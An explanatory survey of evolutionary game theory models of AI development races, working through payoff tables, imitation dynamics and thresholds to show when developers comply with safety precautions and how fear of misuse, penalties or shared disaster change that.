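# Evolutionary game theory of AI regulation: how fear of misuse affects developers' compliance

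## How evolutionary game theory describes developers who comply or cut corners

Evolutionary game theory studies mathematically how behaviours spread through a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well. John Maynard Smith and George Price started it in 1973 to explain contests between animals, and social scientists later used it to study people, mostly to ask why they cooperate. Since 2019 a fairly small group of researchers, many of them working with The Anh Han at Teesside University in England, has applied it to companies that develop artificial intelligence. In these models, a developer can either follow safety precautions or skip them to save money and move faster. The researchers work out which behaviour takes over, and how penalties, customers or public promises change the result.

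In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) write that worry about misuse and hidden bias has led to a demand for regulation, and that regulators who act on it blindly may stifle a technology they don't yet understand. But fear of misuse isn't a variable in their model or in the other core models in this literature. These models include the cost of precautions, the speed gained by skipping them, the prize for finishing first, the chance of a setback, and sometimes the chance that an outsider detects the corner-cutting. Anyone using them to study whether fear of misuse makes developers safer has to specify which of these variables the fear changes.

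### How fear of misuse gets into the models

Fear of misuse affects compliance most directly through penalties. Worried voters ask for rules, the rules carry sanctions, and a sanction lowers what a developer earns by cutting corners. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race model that most later work extends, and that model already includes a crude penalty. In each round there is some probability that outsiders find out what an unsafe developer is doing. If they do, nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round.

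Customers can do much the same without waiting for a regulator. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes discerning users as vital to effective regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly and revise their opinion of its reliability each time. These users gain from adopting a safe system and take a risk by adopting an unsafe one, so developers lose sales when the public is wary.

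*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of modelling, still lists the effect of scandals and well-publicised failures on developers' incentives among the open questions. A developer under public pressure can also promise to be safe and accept a penalty if it breaks the promise, as the 2021 paper on voluntary commitments proposes.

Two other fears look similar but work differently. One is a developer's own fear of disaster. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) represents this fear as the perceived probability of harm multiplied by its perceived size, and in its model cooperation gets easier as that product grows. But this fear is developers' belief about a loss they would share, so it can be absent even when users and voters are terrified.

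The other is fear of falling behind, which pushes the opposite way. Han, Pereira and colleagues include a strategy that starts out safe and turns unsafe once its rival has done so, because staying safe alone means losing ground. Governments feel this too: Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes them investing in AI for fear of missing out, and feeding the talk of a race that made them anxious to begin with. There is some experimental support. When Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a two-player race, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, while their measured appetite for risk did not significantly predict what they chose. (The finding about race position came from exploratory analysis,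 not from the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance.)

Risk in these models also differs from misuse. In the baseline race, an unsafe developer may suffer a setback and lose its own winnings, whereas misuse mostly hurts somebody else, such as the target of a cyberattack. Han, Pereira and colleagues worked out a version in which a disaster also takes away part of the rival developer's payoff, but neither version includes the public as a player, and "social welfare" in these papers means the developers' average payoff. The core models therefore count the harm people fear from misuse only when a fine, a lost customer or a broken pledge lowers the developer's payoff.

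### One round as a payoff table

A two-row table can summarize the method. This one, from the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, shows what a developer earns in a single round, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The numbers follow from three assumptions that Han and his co-authors use repeatedly: the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Developers split the market in proportion to their speed. Two safe developers get 2 each and pay 1 for precautions, leaving each with 1. If only one is safe, it gets 4 × 1/2.5 = 1.6 and keeps 0.6 after paying for precautions, while its rival gets the remaining 2.4. Two unsafe developers get 2 each and pay nothing for precautions.

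A developer's payoff is 1.4 higher if it cuts corners, whatever its rival does. The table illustrates how the method works, but it covers only one round, so it leaves out the prize for winning the race and the risk of a setback, which can reverse the conclusion.

### Copying whoever earns more

Suppose developer A compares itself with developer B. Under the rule that most of these papers use, A takes up B's behaviour with probability

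$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the average payoffs of the two behaviours and β, the selection strength, sets how much the difference between them matters. The curve is the Fermi function from physics, hence the name "Fermi rule".

If B earns 2 more than A and β = 1, A copies B with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If B compares itself with A instead, it has a 12% chance of copying A and ending up worse off. For the same gap, the probability that A copies B falls to 0.55 with β = 0.1 and to 0.5 with β = 0. For the 1.4 gap in the table and β = 1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches with probability 0.80.

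The effect of β depends on the size of the payoffs. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use β = 0.02, which would imply near-indifference to money if the payoffs were small, but the prize in their model is worth 100 per round. They chose β so that a company is at least 90% likely to adopt a behaviour that pays one standard deviation more than its current one. They report that their results also held for values of β that imply probabilities of 75% and 95%.

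Copying can't introduce new behaviours. Once every developer is safe, there is nobody unsafe left to imitate. Modellers therefore let developers occasionally try a behaviour at random, which they call mutation or exploration. Many assume that this happens so rarely that each new behaviour either dies out or spreads to every developer before another is tried. This simplifies the models because the population never contains more than two behaviours at a time. Bova and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that its results often hold even when exploration is well above this very low rate. LaCroix and Mohseni don't use the assumption and set the exploration rate at 10%.

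### From one newcomer to the long run

Take 100 safe developers and let one of them start cutting corners. What is the chance that its habit eventually spreads to all 100? This is the fixation probability, and for a population of size Z the Fermi rule gives

$$\rho=\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}e^{-\beta\sum_{j=1}^{i}\Delta(j)}\right)^{-1}$$

where Δ(j) is the newcomers' lead in average payoff when there are j of them. If payoffs don't matter (β = 0), every term in the sum is 1 and the answer is 1/Z, here 1%: each of the 100 developers is equally likely to be the one whose habit everyone ends up with. That is the benchmark. A behaviour that beats 1/Z has selection on its side.

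In the table above, the unsafe lead is about 1.4 however many developers have switched, which simplifies the calculation. With β = 0.1, a value Han, Pereira and colleagues use for populations of 100, the lone corner-cutter takes over with probability 0.13, thirteen times the benchmark. With β = 1, the probability rises to 0.75. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones has about a one in eight million chance of taking over when β = 0.1.

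These takeover probabilities determine how much time the population spends in each state in the long run. It stays all-safe until an unsafe newcomer takes over, then all-unsafe until a safe one does, and so on. The share of time spent in each state is the stationary distribution. With three or more strategies, the takeover probabilities for every pair go into a matrix, and the stationary distribution is the one that the matrix leaves unchanged. For this table and β = 0.1, the population is unsafe practically all the time. For β = 0.01, it is safe about 20% of the time, even though being safe never gives a higher payoff. Chance has a large effect when selection is weak, and a chart showing "20% safe" in one of these papers may reflect only that effect.

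### When both habits can last

In the table so far, one strategy is clearly better. Now suppose that fear of misuse leads to a penalty F for an unsafe developer, but only when its rival is safe, perhaps because only a safe developer dares to report the other. (This penalty is invented to keep the arithmetic short.) The unsafe developer's payoff becomes 2.4 − F against a safe rival and remains 2 against an unsafe one.

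For a very large population one can ignore luck and use replicator dynamics, in which a behaviour's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is the share of safe developers, the table gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(Fx-1.4)$$

With no penalty, the last bracket is always negative and the share of safe developers falls to zero. With F = 2, the bracket is positive only when x is above 0.7, so the safe share grows if it starts above 70% but falls to zero if it starts at 60%. Although this penalty is larger than the 1.4 that a developer gains by cutting corners, it fails in an unsafe industry because there are hardly any safe developers to trigger it.

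When both states can hold, which one should one expect? In a finite population with occasional exploration, the usual test is risk dominance. Safe is risk-dominant if it does better on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, that is, if

$$\pi_{SS}+\pi_{SU}>\pi_{US}+\pi_{UU}$$

where $\pi_{SU}$ is what a safe developer earns against an unsafe one, and so on. Here the condition is 1 + 0.6 > (2.4 − F) + 2, or F > 2.8. In a large enough population, a safe newcomer is then more likely to convert an unsafe industry than an unsafe newcomer is to convert a safe one. So a penalty between 1.4 and 2.8 can protect safety where it already exists and still leave the odds of change pointing the wrong way.

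In a very large population, the Fermi rule moves behaviour in the same direction as replicator dynamics, though at a different speed, and stops at the same points. LaCroix and Mohseni point out that as β grows without limit, the Fermi rule becomes best response, where everyone picks the option with the highest payoff given what the others are doing.

### Why imitation, and the trouble with a handful of firms

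Ordinary game theory assumes that players know the payoffs, reason about each other's reasoning, and reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Bova and colleagues think this is unrealistic for AI companies, which don't know what a new technology will be worth, and for regulators, who don't know how hard it will be to evaluate. People in that position try things out and copy what seems to work for others, which reasonably describes a lot of corporate behaviour.

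Imitation is a less convincing description of how companies at the frontier behave. There are only a handful of them, whereas the model used by Bova and colleagues has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators. Frontier companies also employ people to plan several moves ahead, and none of them picks a safety policy by copying a random peer. Bova and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less inclined to learn by imitation, especially in the competition to build large language models. They maintain that the method is a useful first approximation, partly because it is closely tied to agent-based simulation and reinforcement learning. They add that even if few companies can afford to work at the cutting edge, there are many applications those companies might enter.

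The objection about the number of developers partly confuses the size of a race with the size of the population. Developers in the baseline model race in pairs, and Han, Pereira and colleagues repeat the analysis for races among several teams. The 100 developers are the population in which habits spread. LaCroix and Mohseni avoid the problem differently, by treating each individual as a researcher instead of a firm. Their 100 researchers represent the global AI community and interact in groups of up to 20. Imitation is more believable among researchers, but it's less clear that individual researchers decide how much testing a company does before a launch.

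With five developers instead of 100, the original table without the penalty, and β still at 0.1, the industry spends about 65% of its time unsafe, whereas with 100 developers it was unsafe practically always. The incentives are the same, but luck matters much more with five developers, and risk dominance, which is a test for large populations, is a poor guide to how the industry will behave.

Bova and colleagues solved their model twice, once assuming that firms imitate and once assuming that they reason with perfect foresight. Under one scheme for paying private regulators, both assumptions led to the same behaviour. Under another, there was a range of cases where fully rational regulators would all have invested in good detection, but only some of the imitating ones did. The choice of assumption can therefore change the forecast, and results that hold under both deserve more confidence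 when the subject is a few very large companies.

### Where the models come from

The payoff table derives from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the repeated version famous, along with the strategy of copying the other player's last move, from which the race models' conditionally safe developer is adapted. Experiments published by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in 2002 drew attention to costly punishment by showing that people will pay their own money to penalise free-riders. Work on reputation added strategies that depend on how the other player has treated third parties. The table above for a single round is not quite a Prisoner's Dilemma, because two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones only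 1. It becomes one if, for instance, an unsafe developer has a 55% chance of losing what it earned. An unsafe developer then earns 1.08 on average against a safe rival and 0.9 against an unsafe one. Cutting corners is still more profitable against either kind of rival, but two safe developers now do better than two unsafe ones.

The idea of AI development as a race in which safety slows developers down comes from outside evolutionary game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set it out in a technical report, which *AI & Society* published in 2016. In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams also feel some enmity e towards each other,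 from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

When no team knows anyone's capability, its own included, the solution takes two lines. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. Against that, the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and now does so with ε more risk. The two balance at

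$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if that comes out above 1. With μ = 1 and maximal enmity, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halve the enmity between two teams and they take no risks at all. The surprising result concerns information. If the same two bitter rivals can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster goes up from a half to two thirds, because the leader now knows when the runner-up is close behind. There are exceptions (when teams know only their own capability, adding more of them can reduce the danger if capability matters enough), but more teams, more enmity and more information usually make things worse.

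All of this reasoning uses Nash equilibrium and doesn't model a population of teams that copy one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such an equilibrium gradually, with each trimming its precautions slightly, then slightly more in response to the others. They calculate the equilibrium but not the steps towards it, which they mention in a footnote as a possible refinement.

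## A race with no penalties: when cutting corners wins

Han and colleagues' race model, posted in 2019 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020, adds a prize and a risk of disaster to the single round in the previous section. Nobody fines the developers or asks them for promises. Whether they end up developing AI safely depends mostly on how much faster unsafe development is, how risky it is, and how long the race lasts.

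### What a race pays

Two developers race to dominate a field of AI, which takes W development steps. A safe developer completes one step per round and an unsafe one completes s steps. The first to finish gets a prize B, which they split if they tie. Along the way, they sell intermediate products in a market worth b per round, which they divide in proportion to their speed. Precautions cost a safe developer c per round. With probability $p_{fo}$ per round, outsiders detect an unsafe developer, which then sells nothing while a safe rival gets the whole market.

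Unsafe developers also risk a setback. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability $p_r$ of losing everything it has gained, including the prize, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk.

Before counting the prize and the setback, a developer earns this in one round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | $\pi_{SS}=\frac{b}{2}-c$ | $\pi_{SU}=p_{fo}b+(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1}-c$ |
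| Developer is unsafe | $\pi_{US}=(1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $\pi_{UU}=(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, these equal 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, the numbers in the earlier table.

Averaged over a whole race, the payoff per round becomes:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | $\frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS}$ | $\pi_{SU}$ |
| Developer is unsafe | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\pi_{US}\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\pi_{UU}\right)$ |

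*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) explains why B is multiplied by s. Cutting corners doesn't make the prize any bigger, but an unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds instead of W, so its prize is worth s times as much per round.

For a short race, Han and colleagues use W = 100 and B = 10,000, with a 50% chance of detection in each round. If the setback risk is 60%, the table comes to:

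| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 1.8 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60.5 | 30.6 |

The race is a true Prisoner's Dilemma, unlike the game in the single-round table. In a population of 100 with β = 0.1, corner-cutting has about a 64% chance of spreading from one developer to all the others, which would leave each with a payoff of 30.6 instead of 51.

### Two thresholds and three zones

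In this race the prize is worth 100 per round and the market only 4, so one can ignore the market. Dividing the remaining payoffs by B/2W gives a safe developer 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets 2s(1 − p_r) against a safe rival and s(1 − p_r) against an unsafe one.

Developers as a group do better if they are all safe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), that is, when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

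Call this the collective threshold. To find out which way imitation pushes, apply the risk-dominance test, which compares how the two behaviours do against an even mix of rivals. Safety passes when 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), that is, when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

Call this the spreading threshold. For s = 1.5 the collective threshold is 0.33 and the spreading threshold is 0.78, which gives three zones:

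- **Compliance zone (setback risk above 0.78).** Safety is better for the group and imitation favours it.
- **Dilemma zone (0.33 to 0.78).** Safety is better for the group, but imitation favours cutting corners.
- **Innovation zone (below 0.33).** Unsafe development pays the group more, and imitation favours it too.

Han and colleagues conclude that rules requiring safety can help only in the dilemma zone. In the compliance zone they are redundant, and in the innovation zone they reduce the developers' total payoff, which is what over-regulation means in these models. A faster shortcut raises both thresholds. At s = 3 they are 0.67 and 0.89, so developers as a group would be better off cutting corners even with up to a two-in-three chance of ruin.

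An industry that starts out unsafe could stay that way for a long time, even in the compliance zone, where imitation favours safety and regulation is supposedly unnecessary. At a setback risk of 90%, well inside that zone, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 7.7 each. But a safe developer that meets an unsafe rival earns only 1.8, because it loses the race. A lone safe developer among 99 unsafe ones therefore has roughly a one in a thousand chance of converting them, a tenth of what it would have by chance alone. Safety prevails in the long run only because a lone unsafe developer almost never converts a safe population. In a very large population with no exploration, the safe share grows only if it starts above about 14%. Han and colleagues don't report these figures, which follow from their payoffs and the formulas in the previous section.

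Within the dilemma zone, a lone developer that cuts corners in an otherwise safe population earns less than the others once the setback risk passes 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 here. An industry that is already safe therefore tends to stay safe for a while if the risk is between 0.67 and 0.78, but in the long run a shift towards unsafe development is still more likely than the reverse.

The innovation zone exists in a short race only because Han and colleagues count payoffs per round. If each developer instead runs one race and counts its total winnings, two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones but risk losing it, so safety is better for the group at any setback risk above zero. The spreading threshold becomes two thirds, whatever the speed advantage. Counting per round makes sense if developers go straight from one race to the next, or if getting the technology sooner is valuable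 in itself. It is harder to defend when the prize is lasting supremacy in a field, because a developer wins that only once.

### Why getting caught hardly matters in a short race

Public worry about misuse enters this model only through the sales developers lose when they are caught being unsafe, and it has little effect. With the short-race numbers and no detection, the spreading threshold is 0.775. If outsiders catch every unsafe developer in every round, it falls only to 0.76, because boycotts take away a market worth 4 per round but leave the developer a prize worth 150 per round.

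Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a developer caught cutting corners loses its sales for many later rounds, but in a short race this changed nothing. As long as the winner keeps the prize, a public that fears misuse can refuse to buy the product and still have almost no effect on whether developers take precautions. To change their behavior, a penalty has to put the prize at risk, for instance by slowing the unsafe developer down, as in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020).

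### Why copying a rival's last move doesn't help

The conditionally safe developer takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move, so it plays unsafe from the second round on if its rival is unsafe.

By the time the conditional developer retaliates, it has already lost the race. With s = 1.5, the unsafe developer completes 1.5 steps in the first round and the conditional developer completes one. They then move at the same speed, so the conditional developer finishes half a step behind and gets none of the prize. Retaliation works in ordinary repeated games because it takes away future gains from the player who defected. Here nearly all the gain is in the prize, and one round of restraint loses it. The conditional strategy therefore has the same spreading threshold as always being safe, 1 − 1/(3s).

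The conditional strategy does better in longer races, where sales matter more. If the setback risk is 60% and the chance of detection is 10%, the published payoffs imply that this strategy becomes risk-dominant over unsafe development in races of more than about 2,900 rounds, while always being safe requires about 22,000.

But the 2019 version leaves the risk of a setback out of the conditional developer's payoff, which is hard to justify because that developer is unsafe in every round but one against an unsafe rival. Including the same risk that its rival faces raises the 2,900 rounds to about 19,000. So most of the conditional developer's apparent advantage over simple safety comes from leaving out this risk rather than from reciprocity.

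### In a long race the advice reverses

If the race takes a million rounds, a prize of 10,000 adds only 0.01 per round. Developers live off their sales, and the per-round table is all that matters. Take a 50% chance of detection and a setback risk of 20%:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 1.8 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.96 | 1.2 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which being safe plays the role of defection. Being safe gives a developer a higher payoff against either kind of rival, so all developers end up safe and get 1 each, although they would have got 1.2 each if they had all cut corners.

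The reason is that detection mostly moves money from one developer to another. When outsiders catch an unsafe developer, its rival gets the customers. That is a serious loss for the developer but no loss for the pair, which loses the market only when both are caught in the same round. Each developer therefore has a stronger incentive to be safe than the group does. The speed advantage doesn't matter to the group either, since two equally fast developers split the market in half however fast they are. The collective threshold in a long race is

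$$p_r>1-\frac{\pi_{SS}}{\pi_{UU}}=1-\frac{b-2c}{b(1-p_{fo}^2)}$$

which is 0.33 in this example and doesn't contain s at all. (That it matches the short-race figure is a coincidence.)

Han and colleagues conclude that more risk-taking is desirable in the long-race dilemma zone, and that less monitoring would raise social welfare. In the example, if monitoring stops altogether, developers turn unsafe and earn 1.6 each instead of 1. This follows from the assumptions only because welfare here means the developers' average payoff, so an unmonitored industry in which every company runs a one-in-five risk of disaster counts as an improvement.

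A regulator using the model would also have to know which kind of race it faces. A race is short when the prize divided by the number of remaining rounds is far larger than the sales from one round. No one can observe the prize or the number of rounds, and developers act on what they believe about them. In the journal version, Han and colleagues cite the Thomas theorem from sociology to make a related point, that believing in a race can have real consequences whether or not the race is real. Developers who expect supremacy within a few years will behave as though the race were short, even if it turns out to be long.

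There is also more than one race to classify. *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough*, the researchers' popular account of this work in The Conversation, describes hundreds of AI races with different objectives, from digital marketing to military hardware. Advice that suits one race could be the opposite of what suits another.

### More competitors, and unequal ones

With N developers in a race, all of them safe or all of them unsafe, each gets 1/N of the prize. The collective threshold in a short race therefore stays at 1 − 1/s. The spreading threshold doesn't. A safe developer gets a share of the prize only if every one of its rivals is also safe, whereas an unsafe developer always gets a share, and a bigger one when fewer of its rivals are unsafe. Adding up those shares over all possible mixes of rivals gives

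$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{N H_N s},\qquad H_N=1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N$$

For s = 1.5:

| Developers in the race | Safety is better for the group above | Imitation favours safety above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

With ten developers, the compliance zone has almost disappeared. One corner-cutter is enough to deprive all the safe developers of the prize, and the chance that at least one developer will cut corners rises with the number of developers. Extra competitors also widen the dilemma zone in a long race, but there the group would gain from more risk. Each safe developer pays for its own precautions out of a market that doesn't grow, so safety costs the group more as N rises.

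Economists have reached a similar conclusion about competition without assuming imitation. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk of catastrophe once a firm succeeds. They also find that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. With the earlier result of Armstrong and colleagues, this makes three quite different models in which more competitors usually mean less safety.

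Who competes with whom may also matter. In the baseline model, any developer can meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues ran the two-player race on networks, where developers race and compare themselves only with their neighbours. The results barely changed on a square grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours. But unsafe development became much less common on scale-free networks, where a few developers have many connections and most have few. This held in almost all the conditions they tried, in both short and long races.

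The simulations suggest that a regulator might influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of its developers, which is encouraging where a few companies dominate. But the simulations include only developers that are always safe or always unsafe, and the networks are standard mathematical ones, with an average of four connections per developer, rather than maps of who actually competes with whom.

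### Harm to people outside the race

When Han and colleagues let a disaster take away some or all of a safe rival's payoff as well as the unsafe developer's, the thresholds for a short race didn't change, because a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has little left to lose. In a long race, unsafe development becomes more common, because a developer has less reason to take precautions if a rival's disaster will ruin it anyway. With no detection and the usual parameter values, the setback risk above which always being safe is risk-dominant rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

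They present this as good news, since it shrinks the zone in which developers are safer than the group would like. (A disaster shared by a whole group, which the next section covers, is a different game.)

According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, many of the most severe risks of advanced AI may fall first on its developers and immediate users, unlike the risks of nuclear weapons. Treating the risk as private is therefore plausible for a system that goes wrong inside the company that built it, but not for misuse, which mostly hurts other people.

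Kolt (2024) argues that organisations building AI systems underinvest in safety mainly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause and because they face pressure to outpace competitors. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose experiment with human players also used private risk, list the omission of this social cost among their study's limitations.

How much difference does it make? The published race models have no term for harm to outsiders, so what follows is a new extension of the model and not a result from Han and colleagues. Take the short race and suppose that each unsafe developer's setback also costs outsiders e times what a safe developer earns when everyone is safe. An unsafe industry then produces s(1 − p_r) per developer and causes an expected outside harm of e × p_r. Safety is better for society as a whole when 1 > s(1 − p_r) − e p_r, or

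$$p_r>\frac{s-1}{s+e}$$

When e = 0, this is the original collective threshold. With s = 1.5, raising e from 0 to 3 lowers it from 0.33 to 0.11. The spreading threshold stays at 0.78 because outsiders' losses don't reduce any developer's payoff and so don't affect who copies whom. The dilemma zone now runs from 0.11 to 0.78. At a setback risk of 20%, a regulator following the original analysis would leave the developers alone, while one following the extended analysis would require safety.

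This calculation counts the harm to outsiders but not what they gain from useful technology arriving sooner. If outsiders also gain three times what the developers earn, the threshold rises again, but only to 0.22. Benefits to outsiders that are proportional to developers' earnings can bring it back towards 0.33 but never above it. Only an extra benefit from speed that developers don't share could raise it above 0.33.

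Even this extension understates the problem of misuse, because it assumes that outsiders suffer only when the developer does. A product can work as intended and still help somebody commit a crime. Suppose the setback risk is zero and skipping precautions leads to misuse with probability m, again with harm e. Society is better off with safe developers when m × e exceeds s − 1, which for the same numbers means when m is above 0.17. Developers, however, have no reason to be safe even if misuse is certain. Fear of misuse can therefore make them safer only by bringing in something from outside the race, such as a fine or a liability claim.

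Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a standard economic model to reach a compatible conclusion, that businesses adopt a new technology inefficiently when they don't account for all the social damage. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption, whereas in the race model a bigger speed advantage always makes more risk acceptable. The models differ in many ways, but this contrast is a good reason not to treat the innovation zone as a general argument for leaving fast technologies unregulated.

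Some risks to outsiders also affect developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) deals with a catastrophe that would hit every racer equally, and even then a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race.

### Races with more than one winner

The *Social physics* review, whose authors include Han and Lenaerts from the original model, criticises existing work for concentrating on winner-takes-all races. It points to open and proprietary language models, which coexist with different specialities and prices. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists several ways in which the winner-takes-all assumption could fail. A number of developers might succeed at about the same time, or espionage, independent discovery or the spread of the technology might prevent the leader from keeping its advance to itself.

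This criticism matters a great deal for the short race, as two more calculations that Han and colleagues don't make show. Suppose the winner takes three quarters of the prize and the runner-up a quarter. A safe developer that loses to an unsafe one now gets part of the prize, and the spreading threshold for s = 1.5 drops from 0.78 to 0.60. If the two always split the prize evenly, it drops to 0.33, the same as the collective threshold, and the dilemma zone vanishes. In a short race, then, the whole conflict between what developers do and what would be best for them as a group comes from the winner's larger share. Harm to outsiders would still be a problem, since it lowers the collective threshold without changing the spreading threshold.

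How unequal the shares are is an empirical question, and the review is inconsistent about it. A few paragraphs before the criticism, it describes AI development as often "winner-takes-most".

The same assumption also means that when an unsafe winner has a setback, the prize disappears instead of going to the careful rival still in the race. If the rival inherited it, the spreading threshold would fall to 0.54, with the winner still taking everything. Which outcome is more realistic depends on the disaster. Competitors gain the customers of a company that ruins its own product, but a public catastrophe may destroy the market for everybody.

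## When developers fear a shared disaster

In the race model, a setback ruins only the developer that took the risk. In a 2022 paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, LaCroix and Mohseni model a disaster that hits a whole group, including its careful members, if too few members take precautions. Their model includes fear of that disaster as a variable. A 2019 survey had found at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, and such documents often come with no means of enforcement. LaCroix and Mohseni wanted to know when researchers would follow the principles anyway.

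Fear of misuse fits this model if developers expect misuse to hurt all of them. A company may care little about the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack but still worry that one bad attack would get every developer's products banned.

### When complying pays

Each member of a group of N starts with an endowment of 1, and either complies with the agreement at a cost c or defects for free. If at least M members comply, nothing bad happens. Otherwise, with probability r, everyone loses a fraction m of the endowment. The average payoffs are:

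| | At least M comply | Fewer than M comply |
|---|---|---|
| Member complies | 1 − c | 1 − rm − c |
| Member defects | 1 | 1 − rm |

Both r and m are perceptions, and only their product matters. A 10% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of 10%. Apart from m, this is the collective-risk game that Santos and Pacheco developed, with climate change in mind, in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (2011). The calculations below use their version, where m = 1.

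In any one group, a defector earns c more than a complier. Compliance can spread only because compliers are more often in groups that avoid the disaster, since each of them counts towards its own group's target. Suppose a share x of a large population complies and groups form at random. A developer's choice changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members comply, which happens with probability

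$$\Gamma(x)=\binom{N-1}{M-1}x^{M-1}(1-x)^{N-M}$$

Complying therefore earns rΓ(x) − c more than defecting. Complying is the better choice when the perceived risk, multiplied by the chance of being decisive, exceeds the cost.

In a group of five that needs three compliers, a developer's choice is decisive with probability 6x²(1 − x)², where x is the share of the population that complies. This probability peaks at 0.375, when half the population complies. If complying costs 0.1, compliance can last at a perceived risk of 0.9, because its expected benefit is then as high as 0.34. At a perceived risk of 0.2, the benefit is at most 0.075 and compliance dies out. The threshold is a perceived risk of about 0.27.

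| Perceived risk | Compliance grows only if it starts above | It then settles at | Groups that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never grows | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 62% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 76% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 84% | 97% |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | 97% |

Compliance never reaches 100% because when nearly everyone complies, one more developer complying rarely changes the outcome. Increasing fear also has diminishing returns. Raising the perceived risk from 0.2 to 0.5 can move three quarters of the population to compliance, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds eight percentage points.

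### Fear isn't enough if nobody has started

Even developers who are certain of disaster won't start complying if almost nobody else does, because their precautions would almost certainly be wasted. With a perceived risk of 0.9 and 10% of the population complying, a developer has about a 5% chance of being decisive. It would give up 0.1 for a benefit worth 0.04.

LaCroix and Mohseni find the same trap. For some parameter values, a mixture of compliers and defectors is stable, but the population still spends most of its time close to universal defection. A growing danger doesn't necessarily move the population away from defection. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the risk of disaster and the cost of complying both change with people's behaviour, and universal defection at maximum risk and maximum cost is still a stable outcome.

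Santos and Pacheco are more optimistic because their model includes random changes in behavior. They studied a population of 50 in groups of six that needed three compliers, again with a cost of 0.1. When the risk was high, compliers were in the majority most of the time, however many there were at the start. By the formula above, roughly six or seven members have to switch at random to get compliance going, and occasional errors and experiments will eventually produce that many. This could take a long time, though, and companies seldom adopt expensive precautions by accident.

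Governments could face the same difficulty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing becomes their best choice if they think the catastrophe is likely enough. But at some of those likelihoods, each country wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.

### Small groups, low costs and modest targets

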